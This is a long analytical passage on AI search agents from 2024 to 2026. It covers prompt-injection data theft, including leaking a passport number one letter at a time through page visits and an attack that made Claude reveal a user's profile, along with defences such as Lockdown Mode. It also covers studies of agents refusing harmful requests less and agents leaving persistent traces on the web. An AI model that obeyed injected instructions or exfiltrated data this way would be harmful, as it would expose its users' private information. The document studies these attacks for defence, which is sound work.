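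The traveller's passport number makes the address of the imaginary picture unique. The crawler can't have seen that address before, unless somebody had already published it, so the request doesn't go out unnoticed. The check works even if the model is completely fooled, because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement or on anyone recognising the injection.

But it doesn't stop the model from choosing among public addresses, and each choice can carry information. Rehberger points out that an attacker with a large website could assign an existing page to each letter and digit, then have the model spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order. With 36 pages, each visit carries up to log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. If the attacker instead used a thousand pages, one for each group of three digits, the model could reveal a nine-digit passport number in three visits.

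This attack takes more work than writing the secret into an address, because the pages must already be in OpenAI's record and the model has to follow a more complicated instruction. Requests may also arrive in the wrong order. Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or not letting the agent open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would make it harder to spell out the secret, but some information would still get out.

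A similar attack worked against Claude in July 2026. Anthropic had allowed Claude's page-reading tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in earlier results, including links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Claude's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site. Anthropic said it already knew about the flaw, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. OpenAI's check would have made this attack harder, because the crawler would have had to find all those pages beforehand.

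OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It does not promise that a public page is truthful or free of hostile instructions. The check protects only the parts of a product where it is installed. Rehberger found, for example, that OpenAI's apps for Macs and iPhones lacked the earlier protection.

### Lockdown Mode and the lethal trifecta

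In February 2026, OpenAI went further and announced Lockdown Mode for organisations, intended for their executives and security teams. On June 4, it began extending the mode to personal accounts. Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached pages and turns off deep research (ChatGPT's long investigations) and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks itself. It also stops ChatGPT from displaying images from the web or downloading files, and prevents users from giving network access to programs written in its Canvas editor.

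Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the mode because it fits his account of how these thefts work. He calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data back to the attacker the "lethal trifecta". A theft needs all three, because a model with no private data has nothing to steal, and one that reads only trusted text should never encounter an attacker's instructions. But people want an assistant that can use their private data and read the web, so Willison thinks the easiest part to remove is the way to send data back.

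Willison also liked that the mode is enforced by fixed rules rather than by an AI system that a devious enough attack could trick. In his view, 99% is "a failing grade" in security, because an attacker will keep looking until they find the remaining 1%. By this standard, even Anthropic's result of no breaches in 129 situations is not enough, since it is consistent with a failure rate of 2%. Willison may be too strict about ordinary use, where an attacker also has to get a page in front of the right person and may have only a few chances. His standard makes more sense for the people OpenAI first had in mind, whom attackers might target for months.

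OpenAI rates the risks for companies that leave some connected apps on. Any reading or writing through an app the company doesn't trust is high-risk. Writing through a trusted app is also high-risk if the administrator can't be sure who will see the result. For example, a deceived model could put a passport number in the title of a calendar event, where anyone who can view the calendar could read it. If only trusted people can see the change, OpenAI rates the risk as medium.

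Reading through a trusted app is also a medium risk, though lower than writing. It can still bring in secrets that an attacker wants to send out by another route. OpenAI gives the same rating to indexed sources, which are stored copies of material such as a company's documents. The model can consult them without contacting the outside service, but they may contain sensitive information.

OpenAI's diagram of Lockdown Mode puts a private copy of the web inside a boundary, and the public web and the attacker outside it. People defended Bing Chat in 2023 by drawing much the same boundary, but Microsoft didn't present it as a safety measure, whereas OpenAI now does. OpenAI, which builds the model, treats searching a stored index as staying inside the boundary and opening a live page as going outside it.

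Lockdown Mode's boundary works in only one direction, however. OpenAI says that hostile instructions can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and affect ChatGPT's answers. An attacker who can't steal the traveller's passport number might still get the model to tell her that her flight has been cancelled. Chalmers thought that information must not leak into the box either, so by his standard Lockdown Mode would hardly count as a box. It comes closer to Lampson's idea of confinement, although the user still has to trust OpenAI with her queries and the administrator with any apps that remain on.

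OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to stop people from stealing data, but it blocks live requests whatever their purpose, so it would also hinder a model trying to contact the outside world for its own purposes. Hilton argued in 2022 that only heavy restrictions would do much good against a very capable model, and that their drawbacks would be too great. Lockdown Mode is a fairly heavy restriction, and its drawbacks are clear from the list of features it turns off. OpenAI has responded by making it optional and telling most users that they don't need it.

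Willison concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined data thief. Users who turn on Lockdown Mode still get no such protection in Codex, because the mode does not change Codex's network access. They can also turn the mode off for a single chat, as the traveller may well do when a cached page doesn't show whether her flight is late.

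## What each added tool did to measured risk, 2024 to 2026

To steal data through a model that can search the web, an attacker needs a hostile web page. Adding a tool can also change how a model responds to its own user, who may be the one trying to cause harm.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to launder money. Giving the chatbot tools could raise the risk in four ways. It might find better information than it learned in training. It might refuse less often. It might be able to take more actions, such as opening an account. Or it might work for hours without supervision, so nobody is there to stop a harmful step. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, cutting off web access would remove the better information but wouldn't restore refusals weakened in training. Most studies change several of these at once, which makes their main results hard to interpret.

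### From search answers to personal agents

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use websites through a remote browser, much as a person does. It could complete transactions, which OpenAI had ruled out for its 2023 browser. The *Operator System Card* (2025) listed harmful tasks, the model's own mistakes and prompt injection as the main risks. OpenAI says a later version has safeguards such as asking the user to confirm transactions, refusing the riskiest tasks, and requiring the user to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email ("watch mode").

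Deep research, ChatGPT's feature for long investigations, followed in February and could also write programs to analyse what it found. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it couldn't open web addresses it had constructed itself, and its programs had no internet access. OpenAI also trained it not to reveal private personal information. Someone's address, job and family may each be easy to find, but a tool that gathers them into one report saves a stalker a lot of work. One outside tester used deep research to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

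OpenAI rated Operator and deep research on a scale from low to critical. Operator got a medium for persuasion and a low for cybersecurity, for autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Deep research got a medium in all four categories. It received higher risk ratings overall even though it mostly read information, while Operator could take actions. The likely reason is that deep research ran on an early version of o3, a stronger model than the GPT-4o behind the first Operator.

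In July 2025, OpenAI combined the two products in ChatGPT agent and added a terminal for running commands and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the terminal could send only GET requests, to download images and certain data sets. In tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that required it, and before all financial transactions. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that prompt injections couldn't extract its contents.

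Personal agents can't rely on these protections as much, because they are supposed to know their users and keep working while the users are away. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. It can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta, writes that Muse also starts other agents to help it, builds its own tools and edits itself. Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended on employees' email and calendars "didn't always work out as planned".

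Meta designed Muse assuming that the agent may already be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of its own cloud computer and doesn't see the user's real passwords. Everything it does outside has to go through Sentinel, a checking system the agent can't override. Meta pays up to $130,000 for reporting a prompt injection that works against one user.

OpenAI's dots followed three weeks later. The company's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents. According to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, works within rules the user can set, and goes through a separate check before it acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices, without being asked to look, that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and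 starts a refund request once the user approves.

The products have moved from tools towards agents, as Branwen predicted in 2016. The risk each step added is harder to establish, because a new tool usually arrived with a new model and new safeguards.

### Why models with search refuse less

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, a paper earlier called *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, compared the same models with and without search. They used five fairly small models, four with 3 to 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each model received two sets of harmful requests, first with no retrieval, then inside an agent that could consult Wikipedia, and then inside two different agents that could search the open web. These are the average shares of requests that the five models refused:

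| | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web, agent A | Open web, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of harmful requests | 97% | 80% | 78% | 83% |
| Second set of harmful requests | 84% | 63% | 61% | 60% |

Access to Wikipedia alone lowered refusals of harmful requests by 17 and 21 percentage points. Replacing Wikipedia with the whole web changed refusals by about 3 points at most, and in one case raised them. Nearly all of the decline in refusals therefore came with Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe safety as declining as access broadens.

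Better information is unlikely to explain the drop in safety, since Wikipedia contains little practical guidance on committing crimes. In a further experiment with Llama 3.2, retrieving a single document was enough to lower refusals, and four rounds of searching for ten documents per round lowered them only slightly more. Better search queries, which raised the share of relevant documents found from 17% to 50%, didn't make the model less safe. Search also didn't significantly change the safety of answers to 250 harmless requests.

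Yu and colleagues also report that agents built on ordinary models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without retrieval. An uncensored model is one whose tendency to refuse has been deliberately removed. The claim is true of many of their tests for stereotyped answers but mostly false for harmful requests. On those requests, excluding agents with extra safety prompts, agents scored lower on safety than the uncensored model in only 2 of 24 comparisons, both times by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

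The study measures weaker refusals, but doesn't show that search itself caused them. Putting a model in an agent also gives it new instructions, such as to search the web and summarise what it finds, and Yu and colleagues suggest that these may make it focus on how to answer rather than whether to. When they told the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards, the agents recovered between a third and two thirds of the lost refusals.

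Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, came closer to separating the effect of the instructions from the effect of the search. They tested WebThinker, a freely available deep research agent in which one model plays several roles, including planner, web explorer and writer. The model QwQ-32B failed to refuse 7% of harmful questions when asked directly and 49% when run inside WebThinker. When a user asked which symptoms to describe to a doctor to get amphetamines, the model alone refused and gave a safety warning, while the agent wrote a detailed report.

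The next test varied the model's role. The model failed to refuse 10% of the questions when it had no role, and between 13% and 22% when it had a role such as planner or editor. When it was instead given a task for that role, derived from the harmful question, the figure rose to between 51% and 76%. Even the planner, whose work mostly comes before the searching, reached 51%. Dividing a request into professional-looking tasks therefore seems to weaken refusals a great deal without help from the web.

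These percentages probably exaggerate the danger, because they count any answer that lacks certain refusal phrases, and even a harmless research plan is unlikely to contain "I'm sorry". When Chen, Li and colleagues had another model judge whether each answer was a refusal, QwQ-32B's figure fell only from 49% to 42%, but that of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, fell from 77% to 10%. The direction of the change is the same by either measure, but its size depends heavily on which one is used.

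*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which compares scientific agents with the models inside them, also warns that an answer that isn't a refusal may be incomplete or technically wrong, and so of no use to a criminal. In that study, safety fell in some agents that had become more accurate on science questions and in others that had become less accurate, so greater usefulness doesn't by itself explain the loss of safety.

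### Refusals lost in training

A model can also lose some of its caution while learning to search. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (formerly *Agentic RL with Search is Unsafe*), Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer ordinary factual questions using a search engine. They then compared the original and retrained versions on harmful requests drawn from a pool of 1,170. Both versions could search during the test, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training.

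Normally, the refusal scores of the original and retrained Qwen models were less than one percentage point apart. Asked how to launder money, the retrained model searched for the consequences of money laundering. But if the user told it to start its response with a search, or the researchers started the response that way for it, it ran three harmful searches, each for a different step in the laundering. The original model searched for something safe and stopped. In the worst case, the retrained model's safety score for search queries was nearly 70% lower than the original's.

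This probably happened because the training rewarded correct answers, and a query that closely repeats the question tends to find them. Searching this way is useful when the question is about geography but a bad idea when it is about money laundering. The results were similar whether the models searched Google or a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so disconnecting them from the live web wouldn't have helped.

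Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied harmful queries, and reduced the reward when a query moved towards it. This restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, with 0.3% more computing and no loss of accuracy. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes another way to train search agents to be both safe and useful. *COMPASS* (2026) aims to correct other unsafe steps during an investigation too, since an agent can do something risky between a harmless query and a harmless answer.

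These academic studies tested models without the filters that companies put around their products. ChatGPT agent has a two-stage filter for dangerous biology that checks the user's messages, the calls to outside tools and the final answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, says in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the best systems refuse over 90% of high-risk biology requests by combining such filters with the model's own training.

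OpenAI's results also show that a product can gain tools without refusing harmful requests less often. On a difficult set of tests for forbidden content, OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 in all eleven categories. In the violent wrongdoing category, 93% of its answers were acceptable, compared with 84% for o3. The agent had extra safety training, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, but it does show that companies can make up for any safety lost by adding them. They don't always succeed, as ChatGPT agent correctly refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the version of Operator built on o3.

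### What browsing adds to a model's knowledge

The main safety benefit of search is fewer factual errors. With browsing, o3 answered 4.6% of questions wrong on SimpleQA, a test of four thousand short factual questions, and 2.4% wrong on a test about people. OpenAI notes that o3 did worse on both tests without browsing. ChatGPT agent had more tools but made more errors, 7.9% and 4.3%. Some of the extra errors on SimpleQA weren't real errors, because the agent had researched the question more thoroughly than whoever wrote the answer key. Yu and colleagues measured the same benefit in Llama 3.2, whose average score on questions about Wikipedia rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

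More accurate answers lower the risk for most users. But they also help users with a dangerous purpose, because errors are one of the things that hold such people back. Seven biology experts who tried a version of ChatGPT agent without refusals thought its wrong details could make someone with a little experience waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

In OpenAI's tests on dangerous biology, browsing helped somewhat on unpublished questions about practical knowledge that people normally pick up in the laboratory. But on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent with browsing did no better than earlier models. Outside biology, browsing made no difference on 97 questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, or on a test of reproducing published AI research, even though the original code for that research was online.

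Browsing can also raise a score because the answers are on the web, which OpenAI calls contamination. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures. The score fell after OpenAI did more to keep the model away from the answers. Removing such answers makes sense for measuring how well the model reasons, but less obviously for measuring risk, since a criminal can use the answer whether the model worked it out or looked it up. The risk depends on whether the information the criminal needs is online too, and the answers to a published exam usually aren't what they need.

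SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent on tasks chosen to show whether search helped. On 15 difficult virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent did no better. On ten questions that required finding a particular publication, or combining several, it got 4 right, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is small, and an agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, would still get at least 4 right about 5% of the time. But the pattern is plausible, because search ought to help most when the answer is in an obscure paper. SecureBio also thought the ability to combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

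OpenAI applied its safeguards for "high" biological capability to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI was responding to a series of small improvements, only one of which was browsing.

### Novices with AI and novices with a search engine

Anyone with a search engine can already use the web, so the practical question is how much an AI adds to it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to weapons and other threats. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as a control group that had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had results from experts with only the internet, and the novices with language models did better than the experts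 on three.

The language models often did even better alone than the novices did with their help. So the novices didn't use the models as well as they could have, and a personal agent that needs less direction might close some of the gap.

This is strong evidence that a search engine is a poor substitute for a capable model. It doesn't show how much the models gained from searching, which would require giving some novices a model with search and others the same model without it. The tasks were also done on a computer, so a fourfold gain in accuracy doesn't show a fourfold gain in the ability to make a weapon, which also takes laboratory skill. OpenAI's experts thought that inexperienced users of ChatGPT agent would still need that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of novices in a real laboratory, the largest public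 one of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

### More actions and longer runs

There is much less evidence about the other two causes. *SafeArena* (2025) tests agents on harmful tasks on websites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 57.6% of them, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. This large difference suggests that the choice of model can matter more than whether it has a browser, but *SafeArena* doesn't test the same models as chatbots without tools.

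More tools don't always make a model more capable of harm. In OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3. OpenAI ran these tests mostly without browsing, to stop the models from looking up the solutions, so the results reflect the underlying model more than its tools. Deep research may even be less dangerous than a plain chatbot for some purposes, such as mass persuasion, where OpenAI thought it too slow, expensive and wordy to be attractive.

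Yu and colleagues found that most of the loss of refusals came with the first document, which suggests that the length of a run isn't the main problem, but their longest runs had only four rounds of searching. Chen, Li and colleagues found signs that harm can build up over a longer investigation. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to detect harmful content and refusals. Material from the web looked neutral while the agent was collecting it. When the agent combined the material in a report, after most of the work was done, its internal activity showed the pattern for harmful content but not the one for refusal.

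Partway through SecureBio's testing, ChatGPT agent stopped running long series of searches and calculations and began answering after about fifteen seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of ten questions fell below o3's. This adds a little evidence that longer runs improve results, though the test wasn't designed to measure this and something else about the product may have changed too.

None of these runs resembles an agent that manages someone's email for months. The user may approve a refund for a television without knowing which of the agent's hundred earlier steps led to it. Meta and OpenAI have replaced some of this supervision with automatic checks. A fair test would compare the same agent, with the same checks, over an hour and over a month.

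### Does web access matter little beside intelligence?

For dangerous knowledge, the evidence since 2022 mostly supports Christiano's view that a model's intelligence adds more risk than its web access. Adding browsing often didn't change the scores of OpenAI's models, while novices given a capable model were about four times as accurate as those with only the web. Deep research also received a worse safety rating than Operator, which fits his view.

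The literature questions are an exception, and they point to a weakness in the comparison. Web access helps a model more if the model can use it well. A search engine did little for the novices in the biology trial and might not help a weak model much more, but a model that can read forty papers and notice that two of them fit together gains a lot. If so, web access will matter more as models improve, rather than less.

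The evidence on refusals fits his claim less well. Yu and colleagues tested versions of Google's Gemma model from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were generally safer, but all of them became less safe inside an agent. Greater intelligence didn't remove the problem in that range, which ends far below the best models of 2026. Taking away the live web wouldn't have removed it either, because Wikipedia was enough to cause it. Better training and outside filters are more promising, and they let developers keep search.

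TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and less than a day later announced dots, always-on agents that ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra. Christiano might have approved of OpenAI's choice to hold back the smarter model and give the older one its own computer.

None of these studies tested that trade-off directly, so they can't show whether it was the safer choice. They also measured what models do for users with bad intentions, not what a model with aims of its own might do. Such a model would probably gain more from a lasting memory, an email account and a month without supervision than from a search engine.

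## What permitted AI search changes in the world, 2024 to 2026

A search can change things outside the system even when no page contains planted instructions and the user means no harm. In March 2026, Anthropic described an odd example, the traces AI agents leave on shopping websites while taking a test.

### Queries that became web pages

The test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Some online shops automatically create a page for whatever a visitor searches for, even if they sell nothing like it. They apparently do this to attract people who type unusual phrases into search engines, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in the LessWrong post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*.

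In Anthropic's example, the query asks for the exact date of an anonymous eighth-grader's first blog post and mentions October 2006 and an anxiety attack while watching *The Ring*. When such a query reaches one of these shops, the shop's software joins the words with underscores and uses them as the address of a new page. It gives the page a title and returns code 200, which means the page exists. A search engine can then index the page. The next agent that gets the same question will probably search for similar words, so the page may appear in its results.

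The shop decided to publish the words the agent supplied. The shop would also be to blame under HTTP's definition of a "safe" request, since the agent only asked for information. A person using the shop's search box could have created the same page, but few people ever look for that blog post, whereas developers give the same 1,266 questions to one model after another.

In 2022, Habryka worried that an AI could leave itself notes on the web. This seemed possible only if the model had write access or if a site stored something when a visitor opened a link, as these shops do. The query about the blog post is 92 characters long. At 6 bits per character, it could hold up to 552 bits, enough for 18 nine-digit passport numbers. The query contains only ordinary search terms, but it shows that an agent with only search and page-reading tools can leave text in public.

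The LessWrong post compares the pages to the scent trails of ants. An ant that finds food leaves a trail, which other ants follow and strengthen, so the colony coordinates without any ant giving orders. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Agents working on the same question tend to break it into similar parts, so their pages should cluster around the same few phrases, which later agents are likely to search for too.

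The comparison fits the first half of the process well, in which agents leave traces where others can find them. The second half requires later agents to search differently because of those traces. The post acknowledges that Anthropic's report doesn't give enough detail to tell whether agents that met the traces converged on the same searches faster. A commenter asked what an agent would gain from learning that another agent had already tried a search. It might skip a dead end or conclude that it was taking a test, but neither amounts to coordination. Ants' trails also fade if no ants follow them, so bad routes can disappear, while the shops' pages stay up.

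Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of agents a copy of the web without the shop pages and comparing the two halves' searches. The post suggests checking which shops create such pages before running a benchmark, then tracking how many pages accumulate.

Anthropic also corrected its BrowseComp scores that month, for a different reason. A better check had found "unintended solutions", in which an agent found a leaked answer instead of working it out. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the counts, and Anthropic made the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

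| Model | Newly found, one agent | Found, several agents working together | Still correct with the leaks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 1,266 | 11 of 1,266 | 8 of the 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 1,266 | 11 of 1,266 | 5 of the 11 |

For a single agent, Anthropic marked the newly found solutions wrong, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A team of agents runs more searches, so it has more chances to come across a leak, but the Sonnet figures differ little between one agent and several.

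The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports rates of 0.24% and 0.87%, which match the 3 and 11 in the table. It connects them to 18 runs in which Opus 4.6 searched for the benchmark's answer key and found it in two, but 18 out of 1,266 would be 1.4%. None of these figures measures the influence of the shop pages, which record agents' searches and don't contain answers as such.

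### What websites pay to be read

Opening a page makes somebody else's computer do some work, and the amount depends largely on the software the AI company puts between the model and the web. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up two websites, asked AI search tools about pages on them and logged every request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools typically sent one request per question. xAI's typically sent six, several at once, and labelled them as coming from an ordinary browser, so a site's owner couldn't tell from the label who had sent them.

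Some of this work is wasted. xAI's tool downloaded the whole of a long page each time but used only the first half megabyte. If it requested a two-megabyte page six times, the site would send 12 megabytes for an answer based on half a megabyte. When a page redirected visitors in an endless loop, OpenAI's tool followed one redirect and Anthropic's followed nine, while xAI's made between 57 and 77 requests. An overloaded server can also send a response specifying how long to wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues set this wait to ten seconds, and none of the three tools waited and then retried.

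OpenAI has also changed its position on robots.txt, a site's rules for automated visitors. Its 2023 browser obeyed the file, but in the 2026 tests the fetcher with the same name, ChatGPT-User, never requested it. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply because a person starts each request. This argument has some merit, since a person's own browser doesn't check the file either. But ChatGPT gives its user an answer instead of showing the site, with its advertisements and other articles. Anthropic takes a different position, and its tool did read the file. The test sites allowed all visitors, so the study shows which tools check the rules, but it could not observe any tool visiting a forbidden page.

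The companies also reduce the load by keeping copies of pages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. OpenAI kept a page for about half an hour, and the other two sometimes kept it for a day or more. If a hundred travellers ask ChatGPT about flight XY482 within half an hour, the airline's server might receive a single request. A publisher that charges for each fetch would be paid once for a hundred answers. The tools sometimes also store a record that a page failed to load, so the page can remain unavailable to them after it is repaired. In the tests, Anthropic's tool did not request a repaired page again during the observation period.

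Requests of this kind are growing fast but are still a small part of what AI companies' bots do. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, found that crawling in response to users' actions grew more than 15-fold during 2025. TechnologyChecker's *AI Adoption Trends Q3 2026*, which draws on Cloudflare's data, puts such requests at 3.66% of AI-bot traffic in the third quarter of 2026. Crawling for search indexes made up another 8.26%, and collecting training data made up almost half. Most of the rest came from crawlers with several purposes. These shares depend on how the requests are labelled, and Cloudflare later reclassified about eight percentage points of its August figures from search to training.

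Larger claims about AI traffic need more caution. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, but their figure of more than half of all traffic includes everything non-human. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for controlling bots. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI agents for access, notes that the two best-known measurements count different things and that neither separates out AI agents.

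For some sites, which pages the bots request matters more than how many requests they make. People tend to read the same popular articles, so Wikipedia keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. Crawlers visit everything, including articles that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to go to a main data centre. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, attributes 65% of its most expensive traffic to bots.

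Ordinary search engines crawl obscure pages too. In 2025, Google's crawler made 4.5% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, slightly more than the 4.2% made by all other AI bots combined. Google's crawler now serves both its search engine and its AI products, so the load it creates can't be cleanly divided between the two. The companies decide how much to crawl and when, and a user's question adds to the load mainly when it triggers a fetch.

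### Visits that no longer happen

Publishers used to tolerate crawlers because search engines sent them readers. In May 2024, Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries that usually sit above the search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the effect on clicks with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. Some used Google as usual. For others, the extension removed any summary and moved the results up to fill the space. The rest were sent to AI Mode, Google's chat version of search.

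On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks on unpaid results, while people whose extension hid it made 0.61, so the summary reduced these clicks by 38%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the summary caused the difference. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, so websites lost roughly ten clicks per hundred searches overall (42 × 0.23 ≈ 9.7). People clicked on advertisements as often as before, and they didn't make up for the loss by searching more.

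Google had argued that the remaining clicks would be worth more to publishers. In a later article with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how quickly they left. But their participants were fairly active web users on desktop computers who agreed to be tracked for money, and people searching on phones may behave differently.

The effect on Wikipedia was much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. Google's summaries weren't yet a standard feature in the European countries where most German readers live. After May 2024, average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article and from 624 to 557 per German one. The English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and the German ones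 89.2%, a ratio of 0.945, or a relative fall of about 5.5% for the English articles. A similar comparison with French gives 4.8%.

Most of the decline in English visits therefore also occurred on the German Wikipedia, where the summaries can't easily explain it. But the 5.5% is an average over all readers of the English Wikipedia, and only about 40% of them are in the United States. If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits would have fallen by nearly 14%. The method also can't rule out another change that affected English readers more than German ones, such as faster adoption of chatbots.

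Stories about individual publishers are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. That period began before ChatGPT existed and two years before AI Overviews reached all Americans. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. The survey has no comparison group like the German Wikipedia, so it can't show how much of the fall came from AI.

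Another common measure is how many pages a company crawls for each visitor it sends back. In the third quarter of 2026, TechnologyChecker counted 4.9 for Google, 309 for OpenAI and 988 for Anthropic. Anthropic's figure had been 5,143 a quarter earlier. TechnologyChecker attributes the fall to Claude sending more visitors to websites, but *terms.txt* links it to Anthropic dividing its crawling among several bots with separate purposes. These ratios also include crawling for training, so they overstate how much AI search takes from a site for each reader it sends.

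Earlier services that collected other people's articles often helped publishers. Studies cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that other publishers lost traffic when Google News dropped Associated Press stories, and that Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News was unavailable in Spain. A complete answer may remove the reason to click that a list of headlines provides. But another study they cite found that Reddit communities got more comments after exposure to AI Overviews, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often.

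AI search caused the lost clicks, but the model didn't decide to withhold them. Agarwal and Sen found that clicks fell mainly when the summary was at the top of the page. Google chooses that position, and readers then decide whether to click. Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of the summaries, but a publisher that opts out may still lose visits to a summary of other sites that appears above its link.

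### What readers do with one answer

Search engines influenced their users long before the engines used language models. In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Everyone could browse the same web pages about the candidates, but the researchers changed the order of the results. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. When the researchers lightly disguised the bias, people showed no awareness of it.

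Neither the pages nor the candidates had changed, so influencing readers doesn't require AI, let alone AI with write access. A written answer gives the company behind it more influence, because the company also chooses the wording and what to leave out. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, a determined voter could scroll down and read the pages that favoured the other candidate. A reader of an AI summary can check its sources too, but rarely does. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 American adults for a month and found that they clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews.

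This makes errors more likely to survive. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues that found AI Overviews on 84% of result pages about baby care and pregnancy. The summaries were inconsistent and often lacked medical warnings. These findings are worrying, but they describe the summaries' content and don't show whether parents believed it.

The experiment by Agarwal and Sen provides stronger evidence about behaviour. Searches were 33% more likely to end without a click when a summary appeared than when the extension hid it. Yet people who went two weeks without summaries found it just as easy to get information and thought the results were just as good. The survey covered people's experience but didn't test their knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the summaries made them learn less.

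Answers can also mislead because they are out of date, even if the page was correct and the model read it properly. Chen and colleagues asked AI search tools for the current value of public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum cryptocurrency's ledger. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Websites' instructions about how long to keep a copy of a page made little difference.

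An eleven-hour-old copy of a page is good enough for someone who wants to know Ethereum's history, but it could make the traveller miss flight XY482. The airline published the right time, and the model reported what it read. The mistake came from the company's decision to keep the copy, though the traveller also chose to rely on the answer. Anthropic's tool records when it fetched each page, so an answer could include the age of its information.

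An ordinary search engine can also show an old excerpt, but someone who clicks on the result normally gets the current page. Readers who stop at an AI answer miss this accidental correction.

### When models read what models wrote

The shopping pages that began as agents' queries are a small example of models finding text that other models wrote. For a more ordinary example, suppose a chatbot tells the traveller that a lounge at Lisbon airport opens at five, when it opens at six, and she repeats this in an online review. Another model finds the review and gives the same time to a blogger, who publishes it too. A third model then finds two pages that agree, although both come from a single mistake.

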